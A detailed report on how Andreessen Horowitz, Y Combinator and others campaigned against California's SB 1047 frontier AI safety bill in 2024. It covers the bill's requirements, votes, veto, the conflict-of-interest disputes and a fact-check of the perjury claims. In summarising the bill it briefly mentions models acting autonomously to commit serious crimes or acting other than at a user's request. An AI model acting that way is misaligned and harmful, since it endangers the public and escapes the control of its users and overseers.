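# The Venture Capital Campaign Against California's SB 1047

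## What would SB 1047 have required, and who could change or stop it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required the companies that train the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and guard against those risks. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

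The bill won every vote, most of them easily. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 in August. But Wiener and the committees kept amending it, and in August they removed or softened several of the provisions that opponents disliked most. The governor then vetoed it. Different people may have caused the weakening and the veto. Venture capital firms campaigned against the bill over the summer, but so did trade associations, some companies that build AI models, and members of Congress. To work out who influenced each outcome, it helps to know what the bill required and at which points someone could change or stop it.

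### Which models, and which harms

The 3 July 2024 version of the bill, the last before the August amendments, matters most here. It was the current text on 15 July, when *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), an article in Fortune magazine, reported that the lobbying had reached a crescendo over the previous few weeks.

The bill applied only to "covered models". Until 2027, a new model counted as one only if its developer used more than 10^26 FLOP to train it and that computing power cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, put the FLOP threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train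 any model then in existence. From 2027 a state office could change the FLOP threshold by regulation, but only the Legislature could lower the $100 million threshold.

That floor was a late addition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes a broader bill that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever the cost, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks. The benchmark test, which was removed by June, could have covered much smaller models as training became more efficient.

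A separate rule dealt with fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on new data to change what it does. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that entailed. Below that level, the fine-tuned model would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have remained responsible for guarding against its dangers. This mattered a great deal for open-source models because anyone can download and modify their trained parameters.

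The Assembly committee's staff had doubts about the rule. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (small chunks of text), while OpenAI advised that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000. Someone else could therefore alter a model with a tiny fraction of the fine-tuning needed to shift responsibility, and the original developer would still have to provide for the risk. The staff wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

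The bill was aimed at "critical harm", a short list of disasters that a covered model or its derivative might cause or enable:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it;
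- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition the committee considered in June excluded harm from information that was already publicly accessible, so a chatbot that repeated a published chemistry text would not have triggered the bill on that ground alone. The definition also did not cover problems such as deepfakes and biased hiring software. Wiener told Goldman that other bills in the Legislature dealt with those.

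### What a developer had to do

The July text, which CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces, required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-resourced attackers, and to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant halting the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives that the developer controlled. Senate staff had called this a "kill switch" in April, and critics also used the name. In June, the Assembly committee narrowed the definition to exclude copies controlled by others, but people continued to argue about what the provision meant for open-source models.

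The center of the bill was a written safety and security protocol. In it the developer had to name specific tests, state which results would be good enough, and explain how the tests allowed for later modification of the model. There had to be enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. The protocol also had to set out the conditions for a full shutdown. Following it had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The June draft defined that phrase only by what it was not: it did not mean full or practical certainty. (In August "reasonable care" took its place.)

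Developers would have written these protocols themselves. They would have had to put senior staff in charge of compliance and send a copy of the protocols to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Government Operations Agency, but they would not have needed the Division's approval before they started training. The Assembly committee's staff stressed that the bill did not create a licensing regime.

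Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place, and make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use the model commercially or publicly, or make it available to anyone else for such use. This was the strongest provision in the bill. Under earlier drafts, developers were to "refrain" from releasing such a model, wording that the Assembly staff pointed out arguably banned nothing. The committee's June amendments replaced it with a plain prohibition.

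After release the obligations continued:

- The developer had to report a safety incident to the Division within 72 hours of learning of it. An incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's parameters, a serious failure of its controls, or the model acting other than at a user's request.
- Within 30 days of first release, and then every year, the developer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the yearly certificate, which included an assessment of the risk that the company's own protocol was not good enough.
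- From 1 January 2028 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year.

The Division would have received these papers, published summaries, issued guidance and charged fees. A five-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen it. The governor would have appointed three of the members, one each from industry, academia and the open-source community, and each house of the Legislature would have appointed one.

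The bill would also have required companies that ran very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut those customers' models down. It would have protected employees who reported dangers, and it proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

### Enforcement

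California's attorney general could sue over any violation. The state's labor commissioner could also sue, but only over the protections for employees.

For violations from 2026 onward, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for each later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum was therefore about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for the next. The July text counted only computing power, at market prices. The June text had counted all development costs except labor, which is close to how summaries sometimes describe the penalties, as shares of the cost of developing the model.

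A court could also order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model, but only if the model had caused death, injury, damage to property or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The July text attached no such condition to the financial penalties, so a developer that never wrote a protocol could in principle have paid a penalty even if no disaster had occurred. The attorney general could seek damages as well, and courts could disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up to escape liability.

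The perjury clause was a different kind of threat because perjury is a crime. The Legislature acknowledged in its summary that the bill expanded the scope of that crime. Opponents emphasized the clause heavily, though they did not necessarily describe it accurately.

### Who stood behind the bill, and who stood against it

In Sacramento, the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside organization that promotes the bill and lobbies for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors, each with a different focus. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supported the bill on the grounds that AI could cause a catastrophe. It is tied to the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a youth movement for "safe and equitable AI". Economic Security California Action was more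 concerned with corporate power. Its director, Teri Olle, called for holding "Big Tech accountable" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, which Senator Scott Wiener's office published when the bill reached the governor.

Investors became the bill's most visible opponents, chiefly Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI companies, and Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator led by Garry Tan. The labs, which are the companies that train the largest models, would have had to comply with the bill. They were mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress lobby in Sacramento every year for their member companies.

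Trade associations opposed the bill first. In early April, CalChamber (2024) was already criticizing it as confusing and infeasible, and arguing that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. By 18 June, 19 organizations had registered with the Assembly committee as opponents, and two more opposed the bill unless it was amended. The list doesn't include a16z, Y Combinator, or any of the labs under their own names. Two small venture funds, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures, had registered in support. Because the list records only formal positions taken with the committee, it is a decent guide to the trade associations' opposition but a poor guide to a public campaign.

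### From outline to veto

Wiener first published an outline of the bill in September 2023, at the end of that year's session. The later dates and votes come from the bill history on FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener publishes an outline | |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
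| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
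| 29 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Bill goes to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Senator Scott Wiener's office announced slightly different totals for the last two votes. Its press release on the final Senate vote gives 29–9, and its *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives 49–15. The correct Assembly total is 48–16, according to the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted no, and two Republicans voted yes.

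Opposition grew as the bill moved through the legislature. No member voted against it in committee before July, and only one senator did on the floor in May. At the end of August, nine senators voted against it, even though the August version required less of developers on several points than the July version. This is what one would expect if a campaign was persuading lawmakers, but it isn't proof. Senate ayes fell only from 32 to 30, so much of the shift probably came from senators who had not voted in May, and roll calls don't record why members voted as they did.

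### Where a bill can change or die

A California bill has to get through a series of gates, and different people hold each one.

A bill goes first to policy committees, which examine its substance and can reject it or require changes before approving it. SB 1047 went through four of them, two in each house. Not all of their changes favored industry. In June the Assembly's privacy committee removed an exemption that would have let developers certify in advance that a model had no hazardous capability. The Chamber of Commerce had called the exemption unworkable because a developer had to decide before training a model whether it would be dangerous. The committee agreed about the flaw and fixed it by applying the full set of duties to every covered model. It also made audits mandatory.

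A bill's author can also amend it, often to address objections before a hearing, and Wiener did so several times. The bill was amended ten times between March and August, five times in each house.

The Appropriations Committees formally weigh what a bill will cost the state. Bills above a certain cost go onto a "suspense file", and the committee later decides the fate of the whole batch in one sitting, with little or no public debate. Many bills go no further, with no recorded explanation, and others come out with amendments negotiated in private. SB 1047 went onto the file twice, on 6 May and on 7 August. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that it came off the second time with "significant amendments". The committee was the natural target for anyone who wanted to weaken the bill in August.

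SB 1047 needed floor votes from a majority of each house's members, 41 in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate, and it was never close to falling short. Because the Assembly had changed the bill, the Senate had to vote on it again, and both houses had to finish by 31 August.

The bill would go last to Governor Newsom, who had until 30 September to act, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). A governor can only accept or reject a policy bill whole, not rewrite it. But the possibility of a veto gives a governor influence much earlier, if the office tells the bill's author what it wants. Newsom's office apparently had not done so as of July. Wiener told Goldman that his team was in touch with the administration and "would love for the governor to provide feedback", and Newsom had not indicated whether he would sign. Anyone who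 failed to stop the bill in the Legislature would then have only one person to persuade, and much less of the lobbying would be public than in a committee hearing.

The Legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of the members of each house, which means 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had received 30 votes in the Senate, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short. Supporters would have needed six more votes from the 15 Assembly members who had not voted and the 16 who had voted no. They would also have had to keep every Democrat who had supported the bill but might not want to embarrass a governor of the same party. By the time of the veto, lawmakers had finished their regular work for the year, an election was five weeks away, and no California Legislature had overridden a governor since about 1980. The Senate never voted on the veto, and the last entry in the bill's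 history, dated 29 September, still lists the question as pending.

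## Which investors fought the bill, and how did they rally founders and the public?

a16z began arguing publicly against SB 1047 almost two weeks before the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June 2024, and Y Combinator followed three days after the hearing. Neither firm had registered as an opponent by the time of the hearing. Over the summer they became the bill's best-known opponents, largely by getting founders, engineers and California voters to oppose it.

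### The people and their holdings

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, was the most famous of the investors. He suggested that regulating open-source companies could lead to global war, according to GovTech's *Will California’s Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report. Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, argued against the bill on the firm's podcast. Martin Casado, another general partner, was one of the most forceful critics among venture capitalists. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer, sent Wiener a 14-page letter in August with the firm's objections. At Y Combinator, the main figures were Garry Tan, the chief executive, and Luther Lowe, the head of public policy.

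The best evidence of a16z's financial interest is its own August letter, in which Andreessen Horowitz (2024) reported more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in "nearly 100 AI development firms", including open-source developers. Y Combinator gives start-ups money and advice in return for shares. In *Why YC went to DC*, Tan (2024) counted 5,000 start-ups and 11,000 founders in its community, and expected to fund more than 500 companies that year, almost all related to AI in some way. Both firms also owned stakes in OpenAI, as the AI policy newsletter Transformer pointed out in *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

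The bill could have cost these investors money even if none of their start-ups trained a covered model. Many young AI companies build on models that Meta and others release for free. Opponents feared that Meta would stop releasing its models if it were held responsible for how others used them, leaving start-ups to pay for a closed model or do without.

Some of the investors' companies were closer to being covered by the bill. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that several start-ups it had funded were among those that had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Raising that much did not make a company subject to the bill, whose threshold counted only the computing power for a single model, but the firm evidently thought some of its companies might come near that threshold. The effect on investors with stakes in OpenAI is harder to judge, because OpenAI would have had to comply with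 the bill but might have gained if the rules weighed more heavily on smaller rivals.

### What they said they believed

Midha objected to regulating models at all. "There should be zero liability at the model layer," Midha (2024) said in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, the edited transcript of his podcast interview. He considered models neutral tools, like databases, and wanted the law to target people who misuse them. He thought it highly unlikely that a model would produce weapons of mass destruction on its own. He was concerned instead about familiar threats, such as deepfakes and spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim), which AI lets attackers carry out faster and on a larger scale. He wanted the country to spend more on AI for defense and thought burdening American developers would help adversaries who were not slowing down.

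He also argued that the bill would favor large companies. He said it was unclear what counted toward the cost of training a model, which might include the data, the researchers' salaries, earlier training runs, or the base model that a start-up fine-tunes. Large companies with lawyers and lobbyists could shape the answers to suit themselves, while small companies and academics could not. He therefore called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would end up using the rules to keep out competitors.

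Casado objected mainly to developer liability. He called SB 1047 the worst of the many AI bills then before American legislatures and said that holding developers liable would break with 30 to 40 years of software policy. He made these remarks after the veto, in the Fortune article *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024).

Tan wrote on 3 June, after a trip to Washington to speak for "little tech", that a handful of very large companies held too much power and that lawmakers should promote open-source AI to give start-ups a chance. He thought worries about bad actors using open models had so far proved "overblown". He also wanted antitrust action, easier immigration for skilled workers, and an end to contracts that stop employees from joining competitors, but he did not mention SB 1047.

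Both firms' beliefs and investments gave them reason to oppose the bill, so their public statements can't show which mattered more to them. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content", Goldman reported. But a16z had also argued against AI regulation before the bill existed, in an open letter to President Biden in November 2023. Casado later told Brice that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should be one voice among several, but "in that case I was actually driving the conversation".

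### From the first complaints to the podcast

Opposition to the bill began before investors joined it. The Chamber of Commerce and some open-source developers were already criticizing it in early April. Chris Lengerich, founder of the open-source community Context Fund, told the online magazine Pirate Wires that his group began talking to Wiener's office in late March and spent about a month asking for amendments without success. That spring, From the New World, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, called on readers to block the bill. It warned that a developer could be liable if someone combined an ordinary email written by the developer's model with a link to malicious software.

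Partners at a16z had already come out against the bill when Wiener defended it at a town hall and promised an amendment to clarify that it was meant to cover only the very largest models. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* listed the a16z partners among the critics, along with the trade association TechNet and the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM.

The campaign proper began after the Senate passed the bill on 21 May. On 6 June, a16z released a podcast episode in which Midha discussed the bill with Derrick Harris, an editor at the firm. According to the page introducing the episode, *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), the bill had received little attention before that vote. Midha and Harris addressed the "tech community" and urged listeners to read the bill and spread the word.

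The edited transcript followed on 19 June. In it, Midha asked people who wanted to help to read the bill, call their member of the Assembly, which had not yet voted, to ask for a no vote in August, and post about the bill on Twitter, where he said many legislators paid attention to people's opinions. The firm published no audience figures with either page, so it is hard to say how many listeners called.

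Midha also said that founders and investors felt "blindsided". Many of them may have, but Wiener had published his outline nine months earlier to get comments. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, an open letter to both firms, Wiener (2024) wrote that Y Combinator was among the first groups he contacted in 2023, that a16z got involved later, and that neither had sent him a detailed proposal for improving the bill.

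### Y Combinator's letter

On Friday 21 June, Politico's California newsletter broke the news that Y Combinator had organized a letter against the bill. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024) reported that more than 140 founders of AI start-ups had signed it. The letter was the accelerator's first public position on SB 1047. Tan's company had its headquarters in Wiener's district, and Wiener was careful at first. He called the matter a dispute among friends and said he had great respect for Tan, though he thought the letter was based on several inaccuracies.

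Y Combinator addressed the letter to Wiener and the chairs of two Assembly committees, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan of the privacy committee and Ash Kalra of the Judiciary Committee. Bauer-Kahan's committee had approved the bill three days earlier. Kalra's committee was due to hear it on 2 July, so the founders could still influence that vote. The Judiciary Committee passed the bill with one member voting against it.

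The signatories thanked the legislators for earlier amendments, then raised four remaining concerns, which ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* summarized. They thought the law should hold people who misuse a model responsible, rather than its developer. They considered the computing threshold arbitrary and likely to become outdated, and they believed the shutdown requirement could effectively ban open-source AI. They also objected that the bill's terms were so vague that judges could interpret them however they liked. In addition, they warned that companies would leave California.

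The most widely repeated argument was that the bill could send developers to prison. The founders wrote in their letter that the perjury clause could do this "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this categorically false. On the day they reported the letter, Gardiner and Korte described the argument as already "parroted across the internet".

The founders asked instead for "a more balanced approach" that protected society without burdening AI more than earlier technologies had been, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). Wiener answered that the bill already did this and asked for something more specific.

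Although the bill was a state measure, the letter drew press coverage abroad. Silicon Republic, an Irish site, covered it three days later, as did ITPro in Britain. In August, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) still quoted the founders' warning that vague language could "kill California tech". The Markup reported more than 130 founders, while ITPro reported 140 companies, probably because the two outlets read the list of signatures differently.

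Sources disagree about who issued the founders' letter. After the veto, Gorrell wrote in *Gavin Newsom Vetos Effective Altruism's AI Bill in Win for Silicon Valley* (Pirate Wires) that a16z and Y Combinator had "co-published" it. Accounts from the time name only Y Combinator. Politico and ITPro both attributed the letter to the accelerator, and Wiener's reply to a16z and Y Combinator referred to "YC's" opposition letter and, separately, to a16z's statements. Even the opponents' own newsletter, From the New World, listed the letter "led by Y Combinator" and a16z's website as separate efforts. Gorrell may have confused the letter with one that a16z released within days of it. The better-supported view is that Y Combinator organized the founders' letter alone.

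### The website and the form letter

Goldman reported that a16z published its open letter about a week before Wiener's reply of 1 July. In it, the firm warned of a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses, and of harm to open-source AI. By 1 July, a16z had also set up a website, stopsb1047.com.

The site urged California voters to lobby their representatives and supplied a form letter for them to send, Transformer reported. It also claimed that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development". Sending a form letter takes far less effort than making the telephone call Midha had asked for, and a legislator's office can easily spot identical copies, but a large number of them still shows public interest in an issue. Transformer didn't report how many letters Californians sent, and Wiener gave no figure when he complained about the site.

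Trade associations and policy groups used similar methods. The Chamber of Progress started an online petition the same week that Y Combinator released its letter. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, posted a coalition letter to Wiener and the Legislature. Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024) quoted the letter at length. Its signatories predicted that even a small movement of start-ups to other states would hurt California's budget, which was already in deficit.

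Wiener answered the two investment firms by name on 1 July, in an open letter about their "letters, podcasts, social media posts, a website". He accused them of "highly inflammatory distortions" and went through their claims one at a time. It was unusual for a senator to give the firms this much attention, as neither had registered as an opponent two weeks earlier. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told Goldman that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

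### The July event

On 25 July Y Combinator held an event at its San Francisco headquarters and invited Wiener, the bill's author, to speak. Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, also spoke. The date comes from the text of her speech, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024). Jonathan Kanter, the Justice Department's head of antitrust, also attended. The event brought founders together with Wiener while he was still accepting amendments, but unlike the letter and the website, it did not include a call to contact legislators.

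GovTech reported that Tan sat in the front row while Wiener was on stage, but the two did not argue in public. Jeremy Nixon, chief executive of a start-up called Omniscience AI, asked whether the bill might discourage companies from releasing models, as he said had happened in the European Union. Wiener thought this was unlikely because his bill was much narrower than the EU's AI law. He also told the audience that the bill would not require developers to be able to shut down models that had left their possession.

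Then Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, appeared as a surprise speaker. He compared the bill to a law requiring makers of electric motors to ensure that nobody used their products illegally, and said that under such a law, "I would stop making electric motors."

Wiener told the founders that he was open to further changes, including some Anthropic had proposed that week. He said he would consider dropping the Frontier Model Division, according to The Markup. He also defended acting at the state level, since he had no confidence that the federal government would act. He reminded them that the tech industry had predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law, and that no exodus followed.

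Tan said afterwards that he still disagreed, because he thought the bill would make it harder for Y Combinator's founders to build new AI tools. Khan, the country's leading competition regulator, declined to comment on SB 1047 directly but stressed the importance of keeping the AI industry open. In her prepared remarks, two months after Tan's trip to Washington, she used his phrase to praise him as "a fierce advocate for little tech companies".

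### Social media, and how far the campaign reached

Much of the argument took place on X. In June, Tan wrote that the bill would have "an intense chilling effect for AI in California". When someone posted a list of organizations supporting the bill, he replied, "EA just doing EA things", a jab at the effective altruism movement. Through posts like these, he told a large audience of engineers and founders which side to take, without making a specific request.

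Gardiner and Korte wrote that "online vitriol exploded" once the Senate had passed the bill, so it began before Y Combinator's letter. The firms joined an argument already under way, although a16z's podcast was part of it from early June.

Supporters of the bill gave different accounts of a16z's role in the opposition. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's sharp attack on the firm's claims, described a16z as the loudest voice and credited it with bringing "exceptional attention to a state-level bill". Astral Codex Ten, a blog that drew on anonymous supporters of the bill, wrote that a16z's campaign got most of the attention on Twitter, but that other opponents mattered too and a16z was "maybe not the one with the most political clout". These judgments are compatible, because a firm can attract the most attention online without having the most influence over the governor. Casado's remark that he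 had been driving the conversation is evidence only of online attention.

There is little sign that the campaign turned the wider public against the bill, and most voters had probably never read a post about it. In a June poll by David Binder Research for the Center for AI Safety, 77% of likely voters supported the bill. Opponents later released a poll with heavily slanted wording, according to Astral Codex Ten. The two sides then agreed on a fairer question, and 62% of Californians supported the bill while 25% opposed it. The drop from 77% to 62% does not measure the campaign's effect, because the questions differed and a sponsor of the bill commissioned the first poll.

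Supporters also got people to act. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) reported more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and more than 7,000 petition signatures. Those are the sponsors' own totals, and it's not clear how they compare with the opponents' efforts.

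The investors' campaign became more formal as the bill advanced, and its target shifted from the Assembly to Governor Newsom. In August, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body, sent its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024). The letter urged lawmakers to regulate specific high-risk uses and warned that the bill might keep California companies from building AI that could defend against dangerous models made elsewhere. On 12 September, NVCA (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on behalf of hundreds of venture firms and the companies they had invested in. By then, a separate website was collecting signatures for *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*.

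### Was it grassroots?

Lowe told Politico that the founders' message was a "grassroots letter" that "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours". He called it the voice of "Little Tech" in California. Critics thought the investors were organizing companies they had funded, and that the two firms were posing as champions of "the little guy" in a fight over rules for the largest developers.

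Both descriptions can be true, since founders may have proposed the letter that professionals then delivered. More than 140 signatures in two days would be hard to collect from people who did not care, or without an organization that already had their email addresses and could get the letter to two committee chairs and a political reporter. Y Combinator had a head of public policy, and its chief executive had lobbied in Washington a few weeks before.

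The signatures are also weak evidence of what start-ups in general thought. If all the signatories came from Y Combinator's community, as Lowe implied, they were a little over 1% of its 11,000 founders, or less than 3% of its companies if each signature represented a different company. Two days was a short time to collect signatures, and many of those founders did not work on AI, so the low share doesn't mean the rest disagreed. But some founders may have signed partly to stay on good terms with an investor whose introductions they needed, though nobody appears to have asked them.

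The bill also had opponents outside the two firms' networks. Context Fund had been complaining since March. Simon Bain, chief executive of the San Jose company OmniIndex, had not signed the letter but told ITPro that regulators were wasting their time on scaremongering and kill switches when they should be looking at copyright and environmental damage. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the start-up Kentauros AI, told Goldman that he had read every version of the bill and still objected to the perjury clause and the vague standards. These objections were genuine, and the investors used their staff and money to publicize them much more widely.

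"Little Tech" is a less precise label. It fits the companies that signed the letter reasonably well, but it fits a16z poorly, since the firm has tens of billions of dollars and a stake in OpenAI. The label also wrongly suggested that the largest companies were on the other side. As Transformer noted in early July, no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill. Google opposed it unless amended, IBM opposed it outright, and Meta had "concerns". Investors could still believe that the bill would favor large companies, which could better afford lawyers, but those companies evidently did not expect to benefit enough to support it.

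Some start-ups and investors backed the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action named Imbue, Magic.Dev and Notion among the companies supporting it. Notion, which builds its products on other companies' models, wrote that regulating the few developers of the largest models would protect everyone further down the chain. Imbue expected that it might one day train a covered model itself but still thought the bill struck an appropriate balance. Two investors, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures, had already registered in support. These supporters were few compared with the 140 founders and the national trade association on the other side.

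### The attack on the bill's origins

Opponents also attacked the people behind the bill. They mainly targeted the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm was one of the bill's three sponsors, over its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of the movement's members consider the risk of an AI catastrophe one of their top priorities. The center had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely tied to the movement. Tan described the bill as "EA just doing EA things," casting it as the project of a small, well-funded faction.

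Pirate Wires (2024) went further on 19 July and accused Hendrycks, the center's director, of self-interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing the safety and security of AI models. The company had launched publicly that Tuesday, two weeks after Hendrycks testified for SB 1047 before the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The bill required outside audits of large models. The magazine argued that Hendrycks could therefore profit from a market he was helping to create by law, and that his company could gain power over the industry by setting the standard for what counted as safe.

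Pirate Wires concluded that the center's Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name". Wiener had asked the center for help with his outline. The center then set up the fund, because the center's charitable status limited how much lobbying it could do, and Wiener asked the fund to co-sponsor the bill. Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, had said on a podcast in May that the fund gave technical advice but that Wiener and his staff "made the final call".

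Hendrycks had begun answering critics on X two days before the article appeared. He wrote that the bill's audits were like an accounting firm's, which check whether a company did what it said it did, and that Gray Swan had no plan to offer them. The magazine replied that an auditor would still need test results, which Gray Swan's testing product, Shade, could supply. This was a stronger version of the charge, because the bill's testing requirements would plausibly have increased demand for such tools no matter who did the auditing.

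The timing fits less well with the idea that Hendrycks designed the audit rule to enrich himself. The Assembly's privacy committee added the requirement in June, and the audits would not have begun until 2028. Pirate Wires also had to correct its article, which had wrongly said that the state's new Frontier Model Division would choose the auditors.

On 25 July, the same day that Wiener spoke at Y Combinator, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on SB 1047 and would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. Fortune (2024) later confirmed that Hendrycks had announced the same decision on X. Astral Codex Ten valued the equity he gave up at about $20 million and took the episode as proof that he could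 not be bought. That figure comes from a sympathetic blog, and a newly launched company is hard to value, but the sacrifice was probably substantial.

The divestment removed the conflict from then on, but Hendrycks had held the stake while advocating for the bill, and critics were entitled to ask about that. They could have asked similar questions of the investors, who kept their holdings throughout. The positions differed somewhat because Hendrycks's organization had helped draft the law, while a16z and Y Combinator were trying to stop it. In both cases, the financial interest was a reason to examine the arguments closely, but it could not settle whether they were right.

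Critics kept attacking effective altruist influence after the divestment. In August the policy researcher Dean Ball wrote in Pirate Wires that Wiener's connection with the movement went back years. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to pro-housing groups, whose cause Wiener had long championed. One of them, California YIMBY, had received $500,000 by the time it sponsored one of his housing bills. The grants show a shared funder and shared interests in housing policy, but not that the money had anything to do with SB 1047.

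Supporters did not deny that people worried about AI catastrophe had helped inspire the bill. Astral Codex Ten reported that the blogger's former girlfriend had explained AI risk to Wiener, who took it seriously and began to think about how he could help. But the blog also pointed out that the coalition was wider than its critics suggested. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group outside the AI safety movement, had contributed CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. Unions and actors joined later for their own reasons. The Center for AI Safety's funding sources could explain why the bill concentrated on catastrophes, but not whether anyone might go to prison under its perjury clause.

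## Were the investors' claims about the bill accurate?

Some of the investors' claims were false, some exaggerated a real feature of the bill, and a few were fair readings of unclear drafting. The two most alarming claims were false: the bill would not have sent developers to prison for failing to foresee misuse, or required them to prove that misuse was impossible. The investors' claims about fine-tuning, vague standards and new liability were better supported, and Wiener's rebuttal also contained errors on those points.

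The bill changed during the argument, so it matters which version each side was describing. Midha's transcript appeared on 19 June, when the 5 June version was current. Y Combinator's letter followed on 21 June, a day after the Assembly printed the privacy committee's amendments. Wiener answered both firms on 1 July, and a16z (2024) sent its reply on 2 August, when the 3 July version was current. On most of the disputed points, the July wording matched what the committee had proposed in June.

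### Prison for failing to foresee misuse

The founders wrote that the perjury clause meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". According to Silicon Republic, they said no other product faced this standard of product liability. Midha said that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI. a16z was more careful in its introduction to his transcript, warning of jail only for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state. NVCA used nearly the same words in August.

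Wiener replied that perjury is an intentional lie under oath, whether on a tax return or a driver's license application. He said that good-faith mistakes, wrong predictions about a model, and harm the model later causes do not count. Section 118 of the California Penal Code supports him. It defines perjury as willfully stating as true, under oath or penalty of perjury, a material matter that the person knows to be false. The founders' claim was wrong because an executive who honestly failed to think of some misuse would not have known that anything in the certificate was false.

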